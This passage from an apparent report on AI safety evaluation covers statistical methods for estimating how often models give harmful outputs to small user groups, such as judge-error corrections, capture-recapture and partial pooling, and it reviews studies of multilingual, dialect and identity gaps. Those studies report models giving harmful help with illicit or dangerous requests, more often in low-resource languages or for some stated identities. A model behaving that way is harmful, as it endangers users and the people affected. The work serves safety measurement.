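Human labels can differ between cultures too. French annotators marked 55% of the supposedly harmless statements as hateful. Sabadin and colleagues also cite research finding that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to overlook toxicity in attacks on Black people and to see it in African American English. A correction based on such labels reproduces the annotators' standard, even if the group's own members would reject it.

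In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) measured judges' accuracy in Arabic instead of borrowing it from English. They compared several guard models with human labels of untranslated Arabic responses and used the best performer for their main results. They expect both false positives and false negatives to be more common in Arabic, because people may refer indirectly to subjects such as mental health, religion and honour.

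A judge can also be more accurate for one model than for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded biology answers from two models. Youden's *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Because the correction divides by *J*, it magnifies any mismatch in the borrowed error rates when the judge is weak. In one of the biology comparisons, a shared calibration led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model.

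### Two judges as two lists

An evaluator can also estimate missed harm without a calibration set, by using the responses that two judges flag as the two lists in a dual-system estimate. People first check every flagged response and remove the harmless ones. The evaluator then multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of responses on both to estimate the total number of harmful responses.

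Suppose that half of the group's 100 harmful responses are explicit and half are indirect. One judge catches 40 of the explicit responses and 5 of the indirect ones. The other catches 40 and 10. If their mistakes are independent within each kind, both judges catch 32 of the same explicit responses and 1 of the same indirect ones, and the estimate is

$$\frac{45 \times 50}{33} \approx 68$$

Together the judges found 62 harmful responses, and the estimate adds 6 that both missed, but they actually missed 38. The estimate is too low because indirect harm is hard for both judges to detect, just as people who move often are hard for both the census and its follow-up survey to find. Estimating indirect harm separately from the rest would give 50 responses of each kind and the correct total of 100. However, the estimate for indirect harm would depend on a single response that both judges caught.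 If they had both caught two, it would have been 25.

Skipping the human check causes an error in the opposite direction. If the second judge also raised 20 false alarms that the first did not, its list would grow to 70 and the estimate to 95. That is close to the truth only because the false alarms happen to offset the harm that both judges missed.

This method has few published uses in AI evaluation. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions two. One estimates how complete a language model's security audit is, and in the other, language models count labelling errors. The second produced valid intervals, but they were too wide to improve on a raw count. Neither estimates how many harmful responses two judges have missed for a group of users. The content-moderation work described above looks for missed violations in random samples instead.

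In his own experiment, Theodoro estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. Two of the logs lost records during the same outages, and the 95% intervals calculated from those two alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the agents had changed by the end, which had gaps for other reasons, raised this to 269. In simulations with recorded agent runs, the problem was hard to detect from the width of the intervals. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end record couldn't show, the intervals were barely wider than before but contained the true number only 19% of the time.

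Language models that serve as judges may well make the same mistakes. Ameur and colleagues report substantial dependence between judges, including two built on the same underlying model, even among cases with the same true outcome and similar length. NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* describes a more favourable case, in which three graders from different companies made almost uncorrelated errors on a reasoning test.

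If nobody checks the flagged responses, two judges are generally not enough to estimate the harmful-output rate, even when their errors are independent. Their verdicts give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the rate itself and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. With a third judge, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, and Ameur and colleagues prove that the rate can then be recovered if all three judges make independent errors and do better than chance.

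### Correcting with the group's own labels

An evaluator who can have people label a random sample of the group's responses doesn't need to borrow an error rate. In prediction-powered inference, the judge labels every response and people label only the sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate on all responses} + (\text{human rate} - \text{judge's rate})_{\text{sample}}$$

In the example with 100 harmful responses, the judge flags 0.45% of all 10,000. Suppose people label 2,000 of them and find 20 harmful, of which the judge flagged 9. The correction is 1.00% − 0.45%, or 0.55 points, and adding it to the judge's 0.45% gives the correct rate of 1.00%. The standard error is about 0.15 points, compared with 0.20 for the human labels alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that the method is unbiased even with a poor judge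 and prove that it is more precise in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Ameur and colleagues compared a related method with a borrowed correction on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. The borrowed correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and only 1.6% of its 95% intervals contained the true value. With randomly selected human checks, the bias stayed below 0.3 points, and about 94% to 95% of the intervals contained the true value.

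A small sample gives much less protection when harm is rare. With only 100 labels in the example above, the sample has a 58% chance of containing none of the responses the judge missed. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at 0.45%.

Averaging the corrections from many groups instead gives a biased estimate if the judge's errors differ even mildly between tasks, as Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. The average correction can differ between groups even if the judge is equally sensitive in all of them. A judge with 90% sensitivity misses 2 harmful outputs per 10,000 responses when the harmful-output rate is 0.2%, but 10 when the rate is 1%.

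Emmenegger and colleagues use other tasks differently, to calibrate an AI judge. Their case study asks whether chatbots answer election questions differently when users state their race or party. Each of its 72 tasks compares one model's answers to 186 questions under two versions of the prompt. GPT-5 mini, the judge, scored how similar the answers were, and people labelled 40 pairs in each task. For each task, the method learns from the other 71 how to convert GPT-5 mini's scores into likely human scores. It applies that conversion to all of the task's answers, then corrects the average with the task's own 40 human labels. A poor conversion can make the result less precise, but the task's own labels still correct its bias. Smoothing the estimates towards one another across groups would not give that protection.

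On the human data, the method produced narrower intervals than ordinary prediction-powered inference, but nobody could check them because the true averages were unknown. In a test where GPT-5 mini's scores stood in for the human labels, the method also had the lowest error. With few labels, however, the intervals in that test contained the truth less often than they should have, mainly because the method used the same labels to decide how much weight to give the judge. Setting the weight in advance improved the intervals.

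For harmful-output rates, the benefit may be smaller. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that once ordinary prediction-powered inference gives the judge the best weight, learning from other tasks can improve its long-run precision only if the relation between the judge's scores and the human labels is curved. A judge that answers only "harmful" or "acceptable" gives two possible scores, and a straight line fits any two points, so the relation can't be curved. The evaluator would need a judge that grades severity or probability. Forty labels would also be far too few, because at a rate of 0.2% they would include no harmful response 92% of the time. Pinterest makes better use of its labels by sampling content with high risk scores more often and weighting the results to compensate. The sampling raised the share of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

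## How much harmful-output rates differ between groups

Researchers have compared models' behaviour across languages, dialects, stated identities and ages. The differences between groups range from undetectable to a factor of three. Nearly all of these studies use prompts that are likely to make a model fail, so their rates are far higher than in ordinary traffic. The gaps still indicate where a rate borrowed from another group would have been wrong.

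### Languages

Some of the largest gaps come from models that can use tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests in each of seven languages. The models could fetch a web page before answering, and the researchers recorded whether they did and whether the answer that followed was harmful. As a control, the researchers gave eight of the models harmless requests in five of the languages.

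| Share of requests | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four small open models** | | | | | |
| Harmful request, page fetched | 61.7% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Harmless request, page fetched | 97.2% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| Harmful request, page fetched and harmful answer given | 32.3% | 32.4% | 40.1% | 46.7% | 45.8% |
| **Four commercial models** | | | | | |
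| Harmful request, page fetched | 39.1% | 44.0% | 43.4% | 73.3% | 55.0% |
| Harmless request, page fetched | 95.5% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmful request, page fetched and harmful answer given | 17.7% | 30.1% | 28.2% | 55.3% | 36.6% |

Fetching a page is not itself a harmful output, but software records it directly, so a judge that reads Igbo badly can't have created the gap. A general tendency to use the tool more in Igbo doesn't explain it either, since the models fetched pages for harmless requests about as often in Igbo as in English.

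The rate that also requires a harmful answer is the closest to a harmful-output rate. For the commercial models, it rises from 17.7% in English to 55.3% in Igbo, so an evaluator who used the English rate for Igbo speakers would report less than a third of their actual rate. Including Igbo in the aggregate would barely help, since if 1% of requests were in Igbo and the rest in English, the aggregate rate would be 18.1%.

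Poor translation might have made some requests look less harmful than the English originals. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the 202 Igbo requests whose translations passed every automated check, the average gap in page fetches across all ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points (95% interval 20.2 to 26.3). However, no native speakers checked the translated requests or validated GPT-4o's judgments of the Igbo and Swahili answers.

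The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched a page for 21.3% of harmful requests in English and 77.4% in Igbo, while Gemma 4 31B's rate rose only from 34.1% to 36.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 39.5% in English to 48.0% in Igbo, but it fetched a page for every harmful request in Lao and Haitian Creole. A language correction measured on one model may therefore be useless for another.

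A group's harmful-output rate can also be low because the model doesn't understand the group's language. Once they had fetched a page, the small open models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% of the time in the four languages with little text on the web (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole). These models could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the requests in the other four languages. Many of their harmless answers in those languages were failures to understand, so such a group's rate could rise when a new version of the model learns its language.

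Labeling a cell only by the language of the request can hide differences in harmful-output rates. With requests in English, translating only the web page did not consistently increase harm. But when the commercial models had to answer in the page's language instead of English, the harmful-answer rate rose by 12.3 percentage points in Chinese and Hindi (interval 9.2 to 15.5). In Igbo and Swahili, the increase was 1.4 points, with an interval that includes zero.

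Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, found smaller gaps among five European languages. They tested eight models that accept sound as well as text on 3,414 requests, some of them in recorded human voices. On average, 5.1% of responses in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages. The models differed far more, from 1.1% for GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral. Unsafe responses for four of the models, with decimals dropped, were:

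| Model | English | German | Spanish | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 5% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5% | 13% | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| Voxtral | 14% | 24% | 28% | 26% | 28% |

Savoldi and colleagues used a regression on odds to separate the effects of model and language. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the event here was an unsafe or borderline response. Voxtral's odds were 30 times those of GPT-realtime-2 (interval 25 to 37). Compared with English, the odds were 2.3 times as high in Spanish (1.3 to 3.9), 2.1 times in Italian (1.6 to 2.7) and 1.9 times in French (1.1 to 3.3). For German the estimate was 1.4, but the interval included 1. The intervals for Spanish and French are wide partly because only three people contributed the released data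 in each language.

Voxtral's harmful-output rate for Spanish speakers was 28%. Its rate over all languages, 21.9%, would have been a fair estimate of this, but its English rate was half the Spanish rate. The average rate over all eight models, about 8%, would have been an even worse estimate, and for users of GPT-realtime-2 it would have been several times too high.

Differences between widely used languages seem to have become small in some newer models. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of single-turn harmful requests. It describes the differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian as minimal, so using the model's overall rate looks reasonable for a Hindi-speaking group with a typical mix of requests. Topic mattered much more than language.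 The model failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal and controlled substances, compared with about 2% of all requests, so a group that often asks about drugs would need its own rate or at least a separate cell.

This is weak evidence about Igbo or Lao, since all seven languages have far more text on the web than either. The test also involved no tools. The older commercial models in the tool-use study had a clear gap between Hindi and English, and it is unclear from the two results whether newer training or the simpler setting closed it.

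A model can respond differently to groups that have equal harm rates. In an analysis reported by The Decoder, Anthropic found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and more likely to question assumptions in English and Russian. These are differences of style, but they would affect the harmful-output rate if uncritical agreement counted as harm.

### Arabic dialects

An evaluator with Arabic data may still have little from speakers of a particular regional variety. Formal writing uses Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak, and often type, in regional varieties. Abdelnasser and colleagues therefore wrote each of their 8,270 harmful prompts in the standard language and in the Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian varieties. The rates below give equal weight to eleven categories of harm and count borderline responses as harmful.

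| Model | Standard Arabic | Regional varieties | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% on average | −0.8 (−1.7 to +0.1) |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% on average | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% on average | +3.9 (+2.7 to +5.1) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% | +2.0 to +4.6 |

For ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak, which were built mainly for Arabic, the harmful-output rate in standard Arabic would have been within about a sixth of the dialect average. Using the standard Arabic rate as an estimate for the dialects would have been least accurate for Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model, even though it was by far the safest of the four in standard Arabic. Its rate in the regional varieties was 2.6 to 4.5 times its standard Arabic rate. A gap of a few percentage points is a much larger relative error when the rate is 1% than when it is 20%.

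The dialect gaps are unlikely to come from judges being less accurate in some languages than in others, because the models almost always answered in standard Arabic, whichever variety the user wrote in. The judge therefore mostly assessed the same kind of text. People checked 1,440 responses from the three Arabic-centred models by hand, and 1,418 were in standard Arabic. The choice of judge still affected the size of the gap. For Qwen 3.8, Llama Guard 4 also found higher rates in every regional variety, while PolyGuard found smaller and less consistent differences. However, PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe.

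### When the gap depends on the topic

Suppose an evaluator knows how often a model fails in each category of harm in English, and has some data in another language but not enough to divide by category. An obvious solution is to measure the average effect of the language and add it to every category's English rate. If *r* is the rate in language ℓ and category *c*, then

$$r_{\ell c} = r_{\text{English},c} + \alpha_\ell + \gamma_{\ell c}$$

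Here α is the average effect of the language, and γ is the interaction, the part of the gap specific to that language in that category. Using the shortcut means assuming that every γ is zero.

We can check this with Nawal and colleagues' results for page fetches. Across ten models, harmful requests in the four languages with little text on the web led to a page fetch an average of 26.2 percentage points more often than those in English. The table adds this difference to each English rate.

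| Category | Requests | English | Four languages, actual | English plus 26.2 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and bullying | 17 | 8.2% | 59.4% | 34.4% | 16 |
| General harm | 18 | 31.7% | 74.9% | 57.9% | 6.4 |
| Illegal activity | 48 | 19.0% | 57.9% | 45.2% | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 41 | 45.1% | 75.7% | 71.3% | 3.8 |
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 27.9% | 53.3% | 54.1% | 3.0 |
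| Cybercrime | 50 | 44.0% | 67.4% | 70.2% | 2.6 |
| Copyright | 80 | 88.2% | 98.5% | 114.4% | 9.1 |

The shortcut's estimate is about right for chemical and biological requests and 25 points too low for harassment. For copyright, it gives 114.4%, which is impossible. The actual increase for copyright was only 10 points, because the English rate was already close to 100%.

Working with odds avoids impossible percentages but doesn't remove the interaction. Multiplying the odds in every category by the average factor over the 296 requests, about 5.3, would give 32% for harassment, where the actual rate was 59%, and 80% for cybercrime, where it was 67%.

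These errors roughly cancel for a group with the same mix of topics as the benchmark, but a rare group's mix will usually be different. If speakers of these languages sent mostly requests in the harassment category, the estimate for them would be too low by nearly the 25 points, even if the language effect and the category effect were both exactly right.

Measuring γ requires responses in both that language and that category, which are even scarcer than responses in that language overall. The benchmark has 17 harassment requests, so a 60% rate for a single model has a standard error of about 12 points. The 51-point gap between English and the other languages is clear only because it is so large and combines ten models and four languages.

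The Arabic results show the same kind of interaction. Abdelnasser and colleagues calculate γ for each category, which they call category-specific dialect deviation. ALLaM's average change was −0.8 points, but two categories changed substantially in opposite directions. The rate of harmful responses about intellectual property rose from 22.9% in standard Arabic to between 28.3% and 40.4% in the regional varieties, while the rate for weapons of mass destruction fell from 19.5% to between 7.4% and 14.3%.

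Qwen 3.8's harmful-output rate over all prompts rose only from 1.4% in the standard variety to between 2.5% and 3.6% in the dialects, but its rate on intellectual-property prompts rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. Adding the overall dialect effect to the standard rate for intellectual property would have predicted about 4% to 5%. This interaction between dialect and category can't be estimated from another model either, since Karnak failed on about 60% of the intellectual-property prompts in every variety, including the standard one.

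### Stated identity

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, tested whether models give more help with illegal acts to some kinds of people than to others. They drew 5,747 requests from Chinese and American court cases and added a statement of the user's age, religion, gender, ethnicity or occupation. When the requests included no such statement, GPT-4o gave harmful help with about 43% of them in both countries, DeepSeek-R1 with 44% of the Chinese requests and o3-mini with 29% of the American ones.

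The table gives 95% intervals for the difference in harmful help, in percentage points. It includes a comparison between types of crime as a reference for judging the size of the identity effects.

| More harmful help for | China, GPT-4o | China, DeepSeek-R1 | US, GPT-4o | US, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly than young adult users | 4.2 to 7.2 | 3.8 to 6.7 | Not significant | Not significant |
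| Non-religious than religious users | 3.3 to 7.3 | 3.1 to 7.1 | 2.2 to 6.1 | 0.9 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minority than majority users | 0.0 to 4.0 | −0.6 to 3.2 | 2.7 to 6.5 | 2.0 to 5.4 |
| Non-violent than violent crimes | 8.2 to 17.7 | 10.2 to 19.7 | 3.5 to 12.1 | 2.5 to 10.2 |

Differences by gender were not significant in any of the four tests, and all four intervals lay within five points of zero. Harmful help was more common for users whose stated occupations were less prestigious. Wang and colleagues also examined DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found that groups it portrayed as less warm or less competent received more harmful help. The model was therefore responding to the identity itself, but a synthetic estimate assumes that it does not.

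Even so, a borrowed rate would have been fairly accurate for these groups. In the American setting, GPT-4o's rate was about 4.6 points higher for non-White users than for White users, a difference of roughly a tenth of its overall rate. A direct estimate from a hundred responses would have had a standard error of about five points, so borrowing would have been about as accurate. The type of crime usually affected the rate more than the user's group did, and an evaluator can put types of crime in separate cells.

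The three models are old, and the differences may have since grown or shrunk. Stating an identity outright is also an artificial way to reveal it, and other cues can give different results.

Voice is one such cue, and Savoldi and colleagues found no consistent difference between men and women. Two of the eight speech models had significant gaps, but these were small and in opposite directions. Several models did worse with non-native English speakers, mostly by negligible amounts. The largest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which more often misunderstood these speakers' requests and gave harmless answers. A borrowed harmful-output rate would look acceptable in that case, even though the model served those users less well.

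### Minors and people in distress

What counts as harmful can differ for children, because an answer that suits an adult may be unsuitable for a child. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested six models on 118 queries where the right answer depended on the user being a child; 43 mentioned a recognised kind of harm and 75 did not. Adding one word associated with harm lowered the paper's measure of failure in five of the six models, by 14.7 to 57.3 points. Those five models performed much better when the wording suggested danger than when only the user's age made an answer unsuitable.

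With 118 queries, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the smallest of these changes is uncertain, but the largest is not. Using the rate for adults would miss most of the problem, because many of the answers to the 75 plainer queries would count as harmless by an adult standard. Sorting prompts by category of harm wouldn't help much either, since those queries don't mention one.

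*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) compares eleven models with a child's age unstated, implied or stated. It scores the quality of answers instead of counting harmful ones, so it can't supply a harmful-output rate. But when no age was given, scores varied more by topic than by model. The models' overall scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Within every model, the gap between the best and worst topics was at least twice that range, and harmless questions scored highest.

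Rates for people in mental distress are harder to find, partly because developers organise their tests by subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate evaluations for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 in evaluations that covered user wellbeing and child safety, but this compares two models rather than two groups of users.

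A failure rate for conversations about suicide describes a category of conversations rather than a group of people. Someone in a crisis may also ask about medication, money or a relationship without mentioning their state of mind, and Kempermann and colleagues' ratings suggest that ordinary answers on these subjects are less safe for vulnerable people.

The harmful-output rate also depends on where people use the model. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Another company's product may not include those instructions, so a rate measured on Anthropic's website could be too low for that product's users.

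In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 2,902 harmful queries of the kind that someone wearing smart glasses might ask, and recorded who would be hurt. Gemma 4 E4B gave an unsafe response to 62.9% of the queries that endangered the wearer and 54.3% of all queries. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the figures were 50.1% and 46.2%. Using the overall rate to estimate the rate for queries that endangered the wearer would have given figures about nine and four percentage points too low. These gaps are between types of request rather than groups of users, but they would matter for people at risk of harming themselves, who are more likely to make requests that endanger the user.

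### From hard prompts to ordinary use

None of these studies estimates how much a typical group differs from everyone else. Researchers usually look for differences where they expect them, and Nawal and colleagues deliberately included languages with little text on the web. Across their seven languages, the commercial models' combined rate of page fetches and harmful answers averages 35%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A random sample of the groups that use a chatbot might vary much less. Selection can also make differences look smaller. Savoldi and colleagues tested only languages that current models handle well, and Anthropic did too, judging by its list of seven. Wachter and Freedman could measure the typical spread of census indicators because they had a sample of areas from the whole country. AI evaluators would need a similar sample of user groups.

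Because these studies used difficult prompts, the 38-point gap between English and Igbo can't simply be added to a rate of 0.2% in ordinary traffic. The odds of a harmful output more plausibly change by a similar factor in both settings, but the studies didn't test this because they didn't measure ordinary traffic.

One way to judge a borrowed rate is to ask how many direct responses would be equally accurate. If the group's true rate is *R* and the borrowed rate is *S*, the standard error of a direct estimate equals the error from borrowing when the number of responses is

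$$n = \frac{R(1-R)}{(R-S)^2}$$

The table applies this to five of the measured gaps. Its last column assumes an ordinary rate of 0.2% and the same change in odds. For GPT-4o, the starting point is the rate without a stated identity.

| Borrowed from and applied to | Borrowed rate | Group's rate | Odds multiplied by | Equally accurate direct sample | The same at an ordinary rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
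| English to Igbo, commercial models with a tool | 17.7% | 55.3% | 5.7 | 2 | About 130 |
| Standard to Moroccan Arabic, Qwen 3.8 | 1.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 | 72 | About 500 |
| English to other European languages, speech models | 5.1% | 10.0% | 2.1 | 38 | About 900 |
| Standard to regional Arabic, Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% | 1.2 | 125 | About 10,000 |
| White to non-White users, GPT-4o | 43% | 47.6% | 1.2 | 118 | About 15,000 |

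On this evidence, borrowing rates between groups looks tolerable for stated gender, ethnicity, religion and adult age, provided that the cells separate the main topics. At ordinary rates of harm, an evaluator would need thousands of direct responses to do better. Borrowing also looks tolerable between widely used languages when a developer has tested them on the same model and found little difference. For dialects, a borrowed overall rate may be good enough for some models, but a borrowed rate for one category of harm may be badly wrong.

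Borrowing looks unsafe for languages with little text on the web, especially when the model uses tools, and for any group whose rate would come from a different model. In the Igbo example, measuring about 130 responses directly would give an estimate as accurate as the borrowed rate, even if harm were rare. The table omits minors and people in distress because the studies provide no comparable pair of rates for them. Different outputs count as harmful for these groups, which is reason enough not to assign them the rate measured for everyone.

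## Partial pooling: letting the data decide how much to borrow

A hundred evaluated responses are too few to estimate a group's rate precisely, but they contain some information that a purely synthetic estimate leaves out. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the group's direct and synthetic estimates. The direct estimate gets more weight when the group has more responses and when groups differ more from one another.

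### The Fay–Herriot model

Most work of this kind starts from a model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. Kawano and colleagues apply it to AI evaluation. One half of the model describes chance. Group *i* has a true rate θᵢ, and its direct estimate *z*ᵢ scatters around that rate with a sampling variance *d*ᵢ. The other half describes real differences between groups. Each true rate scatters around a prediction *s*ᵢ, which the evaluator makes from everyone's data, with a variance σ² that all groups share:

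$$z_i \sim N(\theta_i,\ d_i), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(s_i,\ \sigma^2)$$

The prediction can be the aggregate rate, a synthetic estimate from cells, or a regression on anything the evaluator knows about every group. The best estimate of the true rate is then

$$\hat\theta_i = \gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\, s_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}$$

The weight γ depends on the relative size of two uncertainties. The result is closer to the prediction when chance could have moved the direct estimate far (large *d*), and closer to the group's own data when groups often lie far from their predictions (large σ²). Statisticians call the pull towards the prediction shrinkage.

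Take the aggregate rate of 0.2% as the prediction, and suppose that true group rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points around it. A direct estimate from 100 responses at that rate has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so its variance is 0.20 in squared points, and

$$\gamma = \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.20} = \frac{0.04}{0.24} \approx 0.17$$

If the judge marks two of the hundred responses as harmful, the direct estimate is 2% and the pooled estimate is 0.17 × 2% + 0.83 × 0.2%, or about 0.5%. With 10,000 responses, the standard error falls to 0.045 percentage points and the weight on the direct estimate rises to 0.95, so a direct estimate of 2% would give a pooled estimate of 1.9%.

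The synthetic assumption is the special case σ² = 0. The weight is then zero for every group, so the estimate stays at the borrowed rate however much direct evidence there is. A group with no responses also gets the synthetic estimate, whatever σ² is, because *d* is in effect infinite. Its margin of error still depends on σ². With σ² = 0 the borrowed rate is off only by sampling error, while with σ = 0.2 points it is typically off by 0.2 points. Kawano and colleagues consider it an open question when such a prediction is reliable for an unmeasured group.

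The next table shows typical errors for the same example, assuming that the evaluator knows σ and that the prediction is right on average.

| Responses from the group | Weight on its own data | Typical error, direct | Typical error, borrowed | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.41 points | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.45 points | 0.20 points | 0.18 points |
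| 500 | 0.50 | 0.20 points | 0.20 points | 0.14 points |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.045 points | 0.20 points | 0.044 points |

Pooling is always at least as accurate as the better of the other two methods, but it is much more accurate than both only when they are about equally good, which here happens at around 500 responses. For a group with 100 responses, pooling reduces the error by less than a tenth compared with simple borrowing. For very small groups, pooling is useful mainly because it makes the evaluator state a value for σ, and therefore a realistic margin of error.

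### Where the spread comes from

Direct estimates differ between groups partly by chance and partly because the true rates differ. Since the evaluator can calculate the chance part, what remains is an estimate of σ². Herlihy and colleagues give a formula for groups of any size, and for groups of equal size it reduces to

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{variance of the direct estimates} - d\bigr)$$

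For rare failures this is a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose 100,000 responses divide into a thousand groups of 100. If every group has a true rate of 0.2%, chance alone gives the direct estimates a standard deviation of 0.45 points. If the true rates themselves vary by 0.2 points, it rises only to 0.49. The expected numbers of groups look like this (the second column uses a skewed distribution of true rates, the beta distribution described below):

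| Failures in the group's 100 responses | Groups, if all rates are 0.2% | Groups, if rates vary by 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 819 | 833 |
| 1 | 164 | 139 |
| 2 | 16 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 5 |

The evidence for real differences comes almost entirely from groups with two or more failures. With a thousand groups, there are 17 of these in one case and 28 in the other, and an evaluator could probably tell the two cases apart. With thirty groups, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 0.8, and the data contain almost no information about σ. The formula will then often estimate σ as exactly zero, which commits the evaluator to the synthetic assumption without a deliberate choice.

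The estimate is sensitive to σ. For the group with two failures in a hundred responses, a σ of 0.1 points gives an estimate of 0.29%, a σ of 0.2 gives 0.5%, and a σ of 0.4 gives 1.0%. Instead of relying on one value, Kawano and colleagues use Bayesian inference to average the estimate over all the values of σ² that are plausible given the data. But with few groups, that average depends heavily on what the evaluator thought plausible beforehand. One way to choose a nonzero starting value is Wachter and Freedman's default for the census, which treats the leftover differences as about as large as the measured differences between classes.

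### Why the usual variance fails for rare harm

The weight of 0.17 came from a variance calculated at the aggregate rate of 0.2%. Statisticians usually calculate each group's variance from its own data instead, by putting the group's direct estimate into *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. This plug-in variance makes little difference for common outcomes, but for rare ones it leads the method to absurd results.

A group with no failures has a direct estimate of zero, so its plug-in variance is also zero. Its weight becomes σ²/(σ² + 0) = 1, and the evaluator reports a rate of exactly 0% with complete confidence, even if the group has only ten responses. A group with two failures in a hundred responses has a plug-in variance about ten times the correct one, so its weight falls from 0.17 to 0.02.

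| Failures in 100 | Plug-in weight | Pooled estimate, plug-in | Pooled estimate, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.23% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.24% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.24% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.24% | 1.84% |

The third column hardly changes between one failure and ten. The plug-in variance grows almost in proportion to the direct estimate, so the weight on that estimate falls almost as fast as the estimate rises, and the product of the two stays near 0.04 points. An evaluator using this method would trust every clean record but disregard the bad ones, which is a serious flaw in a safety evaluation.

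Researchers who use the model on ordinary outcomes also encounter the zeros. Kawano and colleagues left out any group whose sampled answers all agreed, because its estimated variance was zero. This removed an average of 0.6 of 34 groups in their benchmark, but it would remove more than four fifths of the groups in the running example. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (Wakefield, Jiang and Wu, 2026) describes the problem for wasting, a form of acute undernutrition. Wasting affects about 4% of young children in Zambia, which makes it about twenty times as common as harm at a rate of 0.2%. Even so, a national survey had no data in 3 of the country's 115 districts, and the variance could not be estimated in 24 districts.

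A normal distribution is a poor fit for the groups' true rates because, with a mean of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, it would give 16% of groups a negative harmful-output rate. *Development of a small area estimation system at Statistics Canada* recommends considering a logistic or log-linear model for rates between 0 and 1, and notes that the agency used one to adjust detailed counts from the 2011 census. For sampling error, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against normal approximations in small evaluations of language models and finds Bayesian intervals much more reliable.

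### The beta-binomial remedy

A simple repair is to model the count of failures directly. Each group's count then follows a binomial distribution, and the true rates follow a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If the true rates have mean *m* and variance σ², the beta distribution has a strength τ, measured in responses, and a group with *y* failures in *n* responses gets the estimate

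$$\hat\theta = \frac{y + \tau m}{n + \tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{m(1-m)}{\sigma^2} - 1$$

For *m* = 0.2% and σ = 0.2 points, τ is 0.001996/0.000004 − 1 = 498. The information from other groups therefore counts as 498 extra responses, about one of them harmful. A group with no harmful responses in a hundred gets an estimated rate of (0 + 1)/(100 + 498), or 0.17%. A group with two gets (2 + 1)/598, or 0.5%. Both estimates agree with the earlier calculation that used the correct variance. The weight on the group's own data is *n*/(*n* + τ) = 100/598 = 0.17, regardless of how many of its responses are harmful.

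After a hundred clean responses, the beta-binomial model gives an upper 95% bound of about 0.5%, compared with 3% from the rule of three. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about how much groups vary, so an evaluator who has guessed σ should say so next to the bound.

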